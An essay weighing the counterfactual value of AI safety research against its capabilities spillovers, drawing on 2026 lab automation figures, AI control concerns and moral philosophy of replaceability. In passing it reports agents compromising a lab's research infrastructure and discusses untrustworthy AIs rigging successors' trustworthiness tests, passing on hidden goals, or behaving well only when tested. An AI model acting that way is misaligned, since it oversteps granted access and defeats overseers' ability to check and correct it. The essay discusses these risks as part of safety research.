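In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, Anthony DiGiovanni raised a similar question about two beneficial kinds of research. He had often heard people say that alignment research has much more counterfactual impact than research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, for instance from conflicts between powerful AIs. They argued that if alignment goes well, aligned AIs can do the s-risk research later, and if it goes badly, people have little hope of shaping the future anyway.

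DiGiovanni answered that AI companies plan to delegate alignment research to AI as well. This was the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's plan. The research to be delegated arguably included the hardest problem, aligning AIs on tasks that people can't evaluate. So anyone who discounts s-risk research because AI can do it later should also discount alignment research.

An aligned AI can do s-risk research once alignment has succeeded, but no aligned AI is available to help align the first one. DiGiovanni mentioned two claims, both apparently common among alignment researchers, that would make this difference matter less. The first is that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate may not be very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to get useful work out of them. The second is that, for harder tasks, people could get help from models that only make predictions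 and don't act on their own, which would pose very little risk of taking over.

The second claim doesn't fit current practice, because companies now delegate research to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Alignment research is therefore harder to hand over safely than DiGiovanni's two claims suggest.

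He didn't conclude that people should leave either kind of research to AI. Alignment researchers had given three reasons for doing some of the work now, and he thought they applied to s-risk research too:

1. People need practice. Unless they have done the work themselves, they won't recognise good work when an AI produces it, or be able to supply examples to train the AI on.
2. Working on a problem shows how hard it is. If it looks very hard, people may need to push for not deploying certain kinds of AI at all.
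3. The first AIs to do the work will help to build their successors, so bad human input at the start could send the whole process somewhere catastrophic. An AI's readiness to enter destructive conflicts may depend on how it makes decisions and what it initially believes, as well as on its values, so alignment alone might not prevent them.

DiGiovanni conceded that alignment work is probably still more likely to change the chance of misalignment than s-risk work is to change the chance of an s-risk, but he thought people overstated the difference.

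One reader replied that they did discount alignment work for this reason. That position is consistent, but it leaves open how large the discount should be. An equal discount wouldn't change how the two kinds of research rank, so people who prefer alignment research need another reason, and the order in which the work has to happen is a fairly good one.

### What the 2026 figures measure

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July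 and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully on its own.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the tasks that its researchers gave them without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

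These rates apply only to work that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Neither company's headline figures separate safety research from capabilities research. Both kinds of research require monitoring training runs, so a 79% success rate at that task raises the replacement share for both.

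METR, formerly ARC Evals, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even a safety assessment can have a capability spillover. Anthropic's redactions prevented one here, but they also made METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

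### Tasks with and without checkable answers

Researchers can most easily hand a task to AI when a test shows whether the AI has succeeded. Capabilities research has many such tests, and a company can eventually see whether its new model is more capable or brings in more money. If an idea fails, the company can usually try another. Safety researchers often have to rely on their own judgement, since a model that behaves well when people test it may behave differently later. If the system is dangerous enough, they may not be able to try again after a failure.

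However, some safety research is just as easy to score, and AI already does it well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests without making it much less capable. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

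For this kind of safety research, r_B is already high. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. A team with several months might have done better than the agents, but by then it would be competing with newer agents.

Models do less well when nobody can score the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The researchers could all be making the same mistake, in which case a model's correct answer would be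 marked wrong.

AI agents also show poor judgement outside safety work, though this may not last. Researchers at OpenAI criticised their agents' judgement, but they also credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce key ideas behind its latest model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

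Suppose a project has a gross benefit of 10 and a gross harm of 12, and AI would soon have produced 95% of the harm without it. If the benefit is a better score on a public test of deception, AI would probably have produced 95% of that too, and the project's net value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the benefit depends on judgement that AI still lacks, AI might have produced only half of it, and the net value is 5 − 0.6 = +4.4. As with human replacements, the second case is possible only if the benefit can be separated from the harm.

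### Who gets the computing power

An AI that could do safety research doesn't replace a safety researcher unless somebody uses it for that work. Training a person for the field takes years, but a company can move AI agents between safety research and other research in a day if it is willing to devote the computing power.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and let independent auditors verify the figures. Their hypothetical sample disclosure gives 64% to capabilities research and 4% to research with minimal effects on capabilities. A company with this split would give capabilities research sixteen times as much computing power, and the headcount argument would apply to chips instead of people. Larsen and Dean count work that affects both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, so the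 64% would include a safety team whose method had a large spillover into capabilities.

Shares of computing power can be misleading, as Anthropic warned when it published how it had divided its own computing power during one week in July. Safety research usually needs far less than training a leading model does. Chen and colleagues used a single chip for each half-hour training run, so even a small share could support a lot of such work.

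When one team gives up computing power, others usually use it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. If a safety team cancels a risky experiment, colleagues may use its chips for capabilities research, much as Todd's displaced job candidate goes to work somewhere else.

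Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can take extra computing power for safety research either from its customers or from capabilities research. Only taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety research more time. In the model, starting safety research early with computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under one set of assumptions, and from 25% to 14% under milder ones. The company in the model also loses little by committing computing power to safety research before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

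### Can people trust the replacement?

A company can get useful capabilities research from an AI it doesn't fully trust, because it will usually notice bad work when the model fails to improve. Bad safety research is harder to notice. If an untrustworthy AI designs the test of whether its successor is trustworthy, the successor may pass when it shouldn't. So distrust lowers r_B more than r_H, at least for research that people can't check.

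In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, working out what alignment should aim for, and making particular AI systems more aligned. He argues that people should track them separately, partly because subtle misalignment in the AI doing the work could cause more damage in some than in others. For example, other researchers can repeat a botched experiment, but an AI that chooses its successor's training data could pass on its own goals without anyone noticing.

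When AI systems do the research, it helps a great deal if other people can find the mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A similar error in an argument that a model isn't deceiving anyone might go unnoticed until the model had done damage.

The replacement also has to arrive before somebody deploys dangerous AI. An AI that can do most safety research may arrive only shortly before then, and could itself be the dangerous system. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will help solve alignment, but accepts that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities.

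This timing also affects how much harm a spillover does. Suppose AI can do most safety research from month 30 onwards and the deadline comes in month 42. If a spillover brings both dates forward by a month, AI still has twelve months to work, and only the period of human research before it is shortened. The harm is smaller than if people had to do all the research themselves. But if the spillover brings only the deadline forward, the lost month comes from the period when safety research would have been most productive.

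### What to do before delegating

People have the strongest reason to do the safety work that must be done before they can delegate the rest to AI. This includes finding ways to monitor and contain AI agents, detect sabotage, and decide whether delegation is safe at all. An AI can help with all of this, but people can't rely on its help until they have some independent reason to trust it. DiGiovanni added that an AI could not easily take over the work of reducing competition between AI companies, which might otherwise push the companies to delegate too soon.

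Work that lets people check delegated research also keeps its value. Chen and colleagues could leave so much to their agents because other people had already built public tests for deception and the other faults. Automation makes a good test more valuable, since thousands of agents can use it to look for solutions. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people could give even untrusted AIs safety tasks with easily verified scores, but would still have to choose what to measure, work out which threats matter and interpret surprising results. Collections of expert judgements, such as those in the 2026 dispute over training AI for conceptual reasoning, could help where no simple score exists.

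Practising safety experiments on such tests could also make an AI better at research in general. Companies already train and test their models on capabilities research, though, and some data suppliers sell tasks made for that purpose. The companies would probably produce most of the general improvement anyway, but they have less reason to build a good test for deception. If a company trusted a model because it passed a bad test, the test could still do harm that nobody else would have caused.

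A researcher who spends the next year improving a model's score on an existing sycophancy test has a weaker case. Agents can already do much of that work, so the researcher needs a reason to do it now instead of leaving it to them.

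## The capabilities researcher's defence that someone else will do it

Capabilities researchers use the replaceability argument too. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He said he partly regretted his life's work, and Fortune (2023) quotes him consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". A safety researcher who discounts their work's spillover into capabilities because a company would soon have made the same advance is using much the same argument, so anyone who finds Hinton's excuse weak has to explain why the safety researcher's is better.

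### Who uses the defence

Sam Altman used a different version before he helped found OpenAI. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation and whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from court records.

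The boldest version of this defence comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilisation, and that governments can delay but not prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They conclude that a company can only hasten full automation or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

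The leading AI companies now talk mostly about competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities got far ahead of safety research. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

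Few people at these companies defend racing for its own sake. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. OpenAI wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also wants slower progress, but he thinks that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". So the companies mainly defend continuing to develop AI as long as others do.

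### Three different claims

Someone who says that others would do the work anyway may be making any of three claims:

- My act changes nothing.
- I will do it more safely than whoever would take my place.
- I am not to blame.

Barnett and his co-authors come closest to claiming that their acts change nothing, at least in the long run. Altman claimed in his email that another developer would be safer than Google. Hinton called his version an excuse, which people usually offer for something they wish they hadn't done, so he was talking about blame.

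A company contradicts itself if it claims both that its decision to build AI changes nothing, because someone else would build it anyway, and that it builds AI more safely than its replacement would. If it does build more safely, its decision changes something. And even if a person is right that an act changed nothing, they could still be to blame for it.

### "My act changes nothing"

A capabilities researcher who finds a faster training method can say that a rival would have found it within months. A safety researcher who discounts their work's spillover into capabilities is making an argument of the same form. Anyone who rejects it from the capabilities researcher must name a difference before accepting it from the safety researcher. The safety researcher may have caused less harm, for example, or may also have produced a benefit that nobody else would have, but neither difference makes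 the spillover more replaceable.

The capabilities researcher can often make a stronger case than the safety researcher that someone else would have done the same work. An engineer who joins a team of hundreds to make the next model slightly cheaper is doing work that many rivals are also doing, while a safety researcher who finds an unusual method may have no rivals. So people who discount the spillovers from safety research because companies employ so many capabilities researchers should discount the harm done by most of those researchers even more.

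Hinton has a weaker claim to this defence than this engineer does. He took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. When he gave his excuse, one commenter on LessWrong replied that he was among the few people who couldn't use it. That may be too harsh, since several people worked out backpropagation independently, but Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper that made it widely known.

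Even a very high replacement share wouldn't justify work that does more harm than good. As Todd pointed out about careers, a smaller impact isn't zero, and discounting benefits and harms equally doesn't change which is larger. The Mechanize essay shows how easily people forget this. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable, then that people should speed it up because it could bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

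Someone can consistently believe that automation is inevitable and want it to come sooner. But automation that arrives a year early brings its dangers early as well as its cures, and if the benefit of that year is large, the harm may be too. The case for Mechanize's work therefore depends entirely on whether automation does more good than harm, not on whether it is inevitable.

The essay's evidence for inevitability is also weaker than it looks. It cites pairs of inventors such as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Like Merton's list, these pairs leave out inventions that had only one inventor. The essay also estimates that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Barnett and his colleagues take this as a sign that inventions follow quickly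 once they are possible. But Soares's imaginary alignment programme failed because it lost just two years.

Critics of Mechanize have mostly attacked its determinism. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit objects that Mechanize's essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. If Barnett and his colleagues were right that people will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever they choose, safety methods would be as inevitable as capabilities, and safety research would be nearly pointless. But their examples suggest a narrower claim. They say governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, but couldn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which had no good substitute. On that reasoning, only technologies that give their owners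 a large advantage are certain to arrive, and many safety methods don't give one.

### Competitive pressure is a different argument

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, likewise calls the pace of AI a "giant collective action problem" in *Import AI 467*.

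A prisoner's dilemma may explain why a company races, but it doesn't make the company replaceable. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither of two companies races, 20% if one does and 30% if both do. Each company adds ten percentage points by racing, whatever the other does, even if it races to avoid losing its customers. A company that describes its position as a prisoner's dilemma is therefore admitting that its choice affects the risk.

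Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a stronger argument. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, a lone pause might raise the risk above 30%. This argument claims that the work is safer with the careful developer than with the others, so it depends on who the others are.

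### George and the worse chemist

The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, has a family to support and can't find other work. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He objects to such weapons, but learns that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without those scruples who would pursue the research zealously. Williams used the case against the view that only consequences matter. On that view, George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that this ignores George's integrity, meaning his loyalty to the commitments that make him who he is.

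One philosopher, who calls this the moral problem of worse actors, thinks George may take the job and might even have to if his replacement would do enough damage. But the work would still be objectionable, so George would also have a duty to say openly that the weapons are wrong, support efforts to ban them, and perhaps give part of his salary to victims of war. If he instead accepts every promotion and moves to an even worse weapons maker, he was never trying to limit the harm.

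The replacement also has to be much worse. Suppose a commander is about to lead a massacre of 1,000 innocent villagers. If he refuses, his deputy will kill the same people and break someone else's finger. Hardly anyone would conclude that the commander has to lead the massacre.

This defence works only when one person's act blocks another's. George can keep the zealous chemist out because there is only one post. An arms dealer who sells rifles to one side in a war doesn't stop other dealers from selling more, so his sales may lead to more deaths. Founding an AI company is more like selling rifles. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, but founding OpenAI did not stop Google from building it. Hinton said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, after which Google raced to release its own. Microsoft's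 chatbot used OpenAI's technology. If Hinton was right, OpenAI, which was supposed to be the safer developer, made Google less careful.

An employee who takes a job at an existing company is in a position closer to George's, although the chemist who loses the job to George may find work at another weapons laboratory.

### Schindler and the informers

People who defend working for a harmful organisation sometimes cite Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner who supplied the Nazi war effort. He used his factories to protect about 1,200 Jews from the death camps, and his munitions factory produced almost no usable shells. Somebody else in his position would have made more shells and saved nobody. In an online discussion of replaceability, one commenter argued that people admire Schindler for much this reason.

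Another commenter, from Hungary, said that many people there had used the same argument under communism to justify working for the regime. Informers later said they had reported only the most innocent things about the people they spied on. Hungarians now agree that they shouldn't have used the argument, and the commenter thought they may have misjudged how replaceable they were. In the 1980s more and more people refused to work for the secret service, with fewer and fewer consequences. Another reply pointed out that each refusal slightly lowers the quality of a regime's henchmen and raises the wages it has to pay.

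Schindler and the informers gave similar justifications, but Schindler's can be checked against what his factories did. He made fewer weapons than a replacement would have, and he saved people whom a replacement would have let die. An AI company that claims to be in Schindler's position should be able to point to something dangerous that it does less of than its rivals. A company that releases equally powerful models just as quickly, but with a longer safety report, has a much weaker claim. If it replies that it has to build dangerous models to study them, it needs to show that the study has made a difference.

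Safety researchers also argue that the work is safer in their hands. Christiano thought early work could steer people towards a cleaner version of RLHF than companies would have built for themselves. This argument has the same form as Altman's, and it is better than simply calling the spillover inevitable, because Christiano identifies a way the replacement would be worse. Both he and Altman need evidence that it would have been worse.

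### Evidence that the replacement is worse

"Someone else" doesn't identify a replacement to compare with the original. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, another American company or, after a longer delay, a Chinese company might take its place at the front. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers applies only to the Chinese company, and only if the pause lasts longer than America's lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this lead is far shorter than the many years of slower progress that safety requires, so he wants companies to pause soon and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He quotes Amodei's second essay on the subject, from November 2026, in which Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

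Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make such arguments for their own models, it promises to match their safety measures or delay until it can. Anthropic thereby accepts that the defence fails when nobody else would soon do the same work, or when those who would are just as careful. But Anthropic will judge for itself whether these conditions hold, and says that it will often lack the information to be sure.

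A company is a poor judge of whether its rivals are worse. OpenAI's founders had hoped to be safer than Google, yet by 2017 they were suspicious of each other. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Elon Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would create an AI dictatorship. But they also feared that the control Musk was demanding would let him become a dictator. An outside body that examined several companies by the same standard would be a much better source of evidence about them than the companies themselves.

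Departures provide another kind of evidence, because people can sometimes see what the replacement does. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, the Canadian company Talisman sold its share of an oil project in Sudan, whose government was using the revenue to fight a civil war. The Indian company that bought the share was less responsive to campaigners. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Judging the effect of his departure would require knowing who took over his work, how long that took, and whether they were less careful.

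When nobody knows what the replacement would do, the comparison has to include the chance that there won't be one. Suppose George would do 4 units of harm in the job and the zealous chemist would do 10. If the laboratory has only a 40% chance of finding such a chemist, and the post otherwise stays empty, the expected harm without George is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so his taking the job prevents no harm on average.

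### Rivals who respond

The replacement's behaviour may also depend on what the first company does. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. If nobody can arrange a global pause, he would rather such companies were in the lead, so that they can agree to stop together for as long as their lead lasts and spend that time on alignment.

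Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause alone and resume if its rivals didn't follow. If a joint pause would reduce the risk by 10 points, and a failed pause would add 2 points by letting a less careful company get ahead, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that rivals follow is greater than one in six. If the company resumes quickly and a failed pause adds only half a point, a chance of about 5% is enough. Irving admits that companies may struggle to follow a conditional plan, because the evidence about what their rivals will do is ambiguous. Still, a company that assumes its rivals will race regardless ignores the possibility that its own pause could change what they do.

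The same applies to safety teams on a smaller scale. If a respected team withholds a risky method and explains why, other safety teams may do the same. Others would then be less likely to cause the spillover anyway than it seemed when the team took everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

### Small accelerations that add up

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that Glover judged acts by their consequences. He thought that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but that people often mistakenly believe their acts make none.

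One such mistake is to compare an effect with the size of the whole problem. A donation that doesn't end a famine may still save someone's life. A spillover can be a tiny part of AI progress and still take several days away from everyone trying to prevent a catastrophe. People also overlook what Glover called spirals, in which a small effect feeds on itself. A political party that loses a few votes looks less likely to win, so more voters desert it. One company's early release can likewise lead a rival to hurry, which gives the first company a reason to hurry more.

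Glover's best-known example concerns 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit took one villager's plate, each would have stolen a lunch. If instead each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of any single bean, but the bandits still leave with all 10,000 beans and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, even if nobody could detect that bandit's effect on any one plate.

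Research that brings powerful AI slightly closer resembles this theft. Suppose 100 safety researchers each bring its arrival forward by three days, after allowing for what others would have done. If these effects add up, together they bring it forward by 300 days. Conjecture raises this worry about Christiano's reasoning, and adds that because any group can advance capabilities without asking the others, more groups are likely to do so than would be ideal.

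But the benefits add up as well. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points of risk per lost month, each researcher's three lost days add 0.03 points. If each researcher's work reduces the risk by 0.1 points, the net benefit is 0.07 points each, or 7 points for all hundred. The total spillover is large, but summing it across researchers doesn't make useful research harmful.

The replaceability discount can fail for a field as a whole when its researchers are each other's replacements. If a safety team's spillover is 90% replaceable only because other safety teams would have caused it, the discount disappears when all the teams decide together, but it remains if companies would have caused the spillover. Suppose safety research has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12. If only other safety teams would have produced the benefit, but companies would have caused nine tenths of the harm anyway, the field's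 net value is 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. If nobody outside the field would have done any of the research, as Habryka partly suspected of RLHF, the net value is 10 − 12 = −2.

If all safety researchers stopped, companies would still produce many of the spillovers from safety research. Capabilities researchers can't make the same argument as a profession, because if they all stopped, nobody would be left to do their work. An individual capabilities researcher can still say that one resignation changes little.

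### When no single act seems to matter

Some harms are hard to divide among the individual acts that contribute to them. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers a shopper who buys a chicken from a supermarket. A single sale seems not to affect how many chickens the shop orders, although farms would raise far fewer if several hundred thousand people stopped buying them. Kagan rejects the conclusion that a single purchase makes no difference. Suppose the shop orders a crate of 25 chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase leads on average to one more chicken being ordered.

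A small spillover may work in the same way. Most papers won't change any company's plans, but one might provide the last impressive result that persuades investors to pay for a large data centre. A safety paper might also provide the last piece of evidence that persuades a company to hold back a model. In both cases, a researcher should multiply the small chance by the large effect instead of treating the chance as zero.

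Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that seems to have no trigger. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. If everyone pours their pint into a shared water cart, the men will be relieved. But each pint gives each man only one extra drop, which makes no difference to how he feels. Each person could therefore say they have no reason to contribute.

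One common answer is that each person belongs to a group that makes a difference, and another is that leaving the work to others would be unfair. Nefsky thinks neither is enough, because unless adding a pint could play a significant part in relieving the men, it is unclear why belonging to the group or being fair would give anyone a reason to add it.

This counts against the quick reply that capabilities researchers share in the harm simply because they belong to an industry that builds dangerous AI. A critic still has to say what a particular researcher's work contributes. But this is usually easier than in the desert case, because bringing powerful AI a day closer is a real change even if nobody notices it.

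### Two researchers and one discovery

The hardest case for counterfactual impact is when two people each do enough to produce the whole effect. Suppose researchers A and B publish the same method in the same week. Without A's paper, B's would have had the same effect, so A's counterfactual impact is 0. By the same reasoning, B's is also 0, yet together they produced the whole effect.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this result. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, works out how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all the possible orders. If A arrives first, A adds the whole effect, V, and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore

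(V + 0) / 2 = V / 2,

and B's is the same. The method also corrects the opposite error, in the case of the two co-founders who could not have started their company alone. Whichever founder arrives second adds the whole company, so each gets half instead of all of it.

Shapley values avoid the conclusion that nobody did anything, because the shares always add up to the whole effect. But they don't favour safety work, since a safety researcher who takes half the credit for a method must also take half the blame. If the method has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, A and B each get 5 of the benefit and 6 of the harm. Each has a net value of −1, which adds up to the method's full −2.

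As with replacement shares, the researchers' shares differ only when their contributions do. Suppose both papers contain the method that does the harm, but only A's contains the safeguards that produce the entire benefit. A then gets all 10 units of the benefit and still gets 6 of the harm, for a net value of +4, while B gets −6. To claim this difference, A would have to show that B's paper lacked the safeguards.

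The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If 100 laboratories could each have produced the harm alone, and all of them count, each is assigned a hundredth of it. A capabilities researcher could reduce their own share almost to nothing by listing enough potential rivals.

Kagan makes a more basic objection to dividing a result equally among the people who produced it, which is that a person's share doesn't show what that person's act changed. The objection applies to Shapley values too. If B will certainly publish, A can't prevent half the harm by holding back. A Shapley value may be a fair way to divide responsibility afterwards, but A still needs to know the counterfactual impact when deciding what to do. If A can persuade B to hold back as well, the two of them can prevent all of the harm.

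### Blame without a difference

Suppose two people independently shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shot changed whether the victim died, but no court would acquit both shooters for that reason. So even if Hinton was right that others would have done his work, that alone doesn't make him blameless. The same is true of a safety researcher whose spillover was replaceable.

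People can also owe something for a harm without having acted wrongly. Nefsky discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, in which two friends go on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a bed of flowers and ruins it. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but perhaps should still apologise to the gardener or help pay for the damage, because they were having the picnic together. A safety researcher whose colleagues turn a careful method into a reckless product may be in a similar position. Replaceability also can't settle whether people have stricter duties not to cause harm than to do good, or whether it matters that the researcher never intended the harm.

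### Who counts the founding of AI companies

The same disagreement about credit and blame arises over efforts to build the safety field by recruiting and training people. Critics say these efforts helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so did more harm than good. In a 2026 online discussion, one commenter replied that anyone who counts the costs this broadly must "count the benefits as broadly". Those benefits include a long public record of taking the dangers seriously, and a community that people now turn to for advice on what to do about AI. The commenter thought these might outweigh the harm the companies did by speeding up AI.

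The critics could count only direct effects, such as papers written by trained researchers, but then they would have to exclude both the founding of OpenAI and the public record. They can't count harms that depended on several other people's decisions while counting only the direct benefits, and the field's defenders can't do the reverse.

Counting evenly doesn't settle whether the total is positive. The same commenter found it plausible, though not obvious, that field-building had been strongly harmful so far, and wanted to judge different kinds separately. Some programmes mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, while others put people in jobs where their main incentive is to help the public understand what is happening. A programme of the first kind shouldn't get credit for warnings that the second kind made possible.

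## Whether harms and benefits may be discounted differently on moral grounds

Suppose a company would have produced nine tenths of a method's benefit and nine tenths of its harm if a safety researcher had not developed it. On those facts alone, the researcher has no reason to discount the harm more than the benefit. But many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to do good, and that it matters who causes a harm as well as whether it happens. If they are right, the researcher might be morally required to discount the two differently, even though the company would have produced the same share of each.

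### Harm that would have happened anyway

Todd warned readers of 80,000 Hours against ignoring the harm done in a replaceable job. He gave the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim just beforehand, even though the victim was going to die anyway. Todd thought this would be wrong under most non-consequentialist theories, in which consequences aren't all that matters.

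Benefits don't seem to work this way. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine that you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people you can't reach. Clearly you should hand over the vial. They contrast this with a driver who can reach five drowning people in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must let the five die. So there seems to be a strong reason not to kill someone yourself, but no matching reason to do the saving yourself.

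This difference counts against the safety researcher. If a company would have supplied the benefit anyway, the researcher has little reason to supply it, but may still have a strong reason not to cause the harm. Suppose a method has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, and others would have produced nine tenths of each. Discounting both gives 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, while discounting only the benefit gives 1 − 4 = −3. The work avoids a net loss only if the researcher may discount the harm by at least three quarters. A researcher who answers the consistency objection by saying that morality treats harms and benefits differently will therefore usually weaken their own case.

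Discounting harm less differs from giving it more weight. If each unit of harm counted as much as two units of benefit, and both replacement shares were r, the balance would be (1 − r)(B − 2H), and replaceability still couldn't change its sign. The hitman example supports the stronger claim that replaceability hardly reduces the harm. In a doctoral thesis, Unruh argues that people can do harm in two ways, by making a difference to someone's harmed condition or by causally contributing to it. Someone who shoots before the hitman contributes to a death while making almost no difference to it. The replaceability argument is a defence only against the charge of making a difference.

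A spillover does damage only if companies choose to build something dangerous with it, so a safety researcher might deny having done any harm. But MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. They think the trader should refuse, even though the dictator does the killing and would otherwise buy the weapons from a less scrupulous competitor. If other people's choices excused the safety researcher, they would also excuse many capabilities researchers, since most of them don't decide what their companies release.

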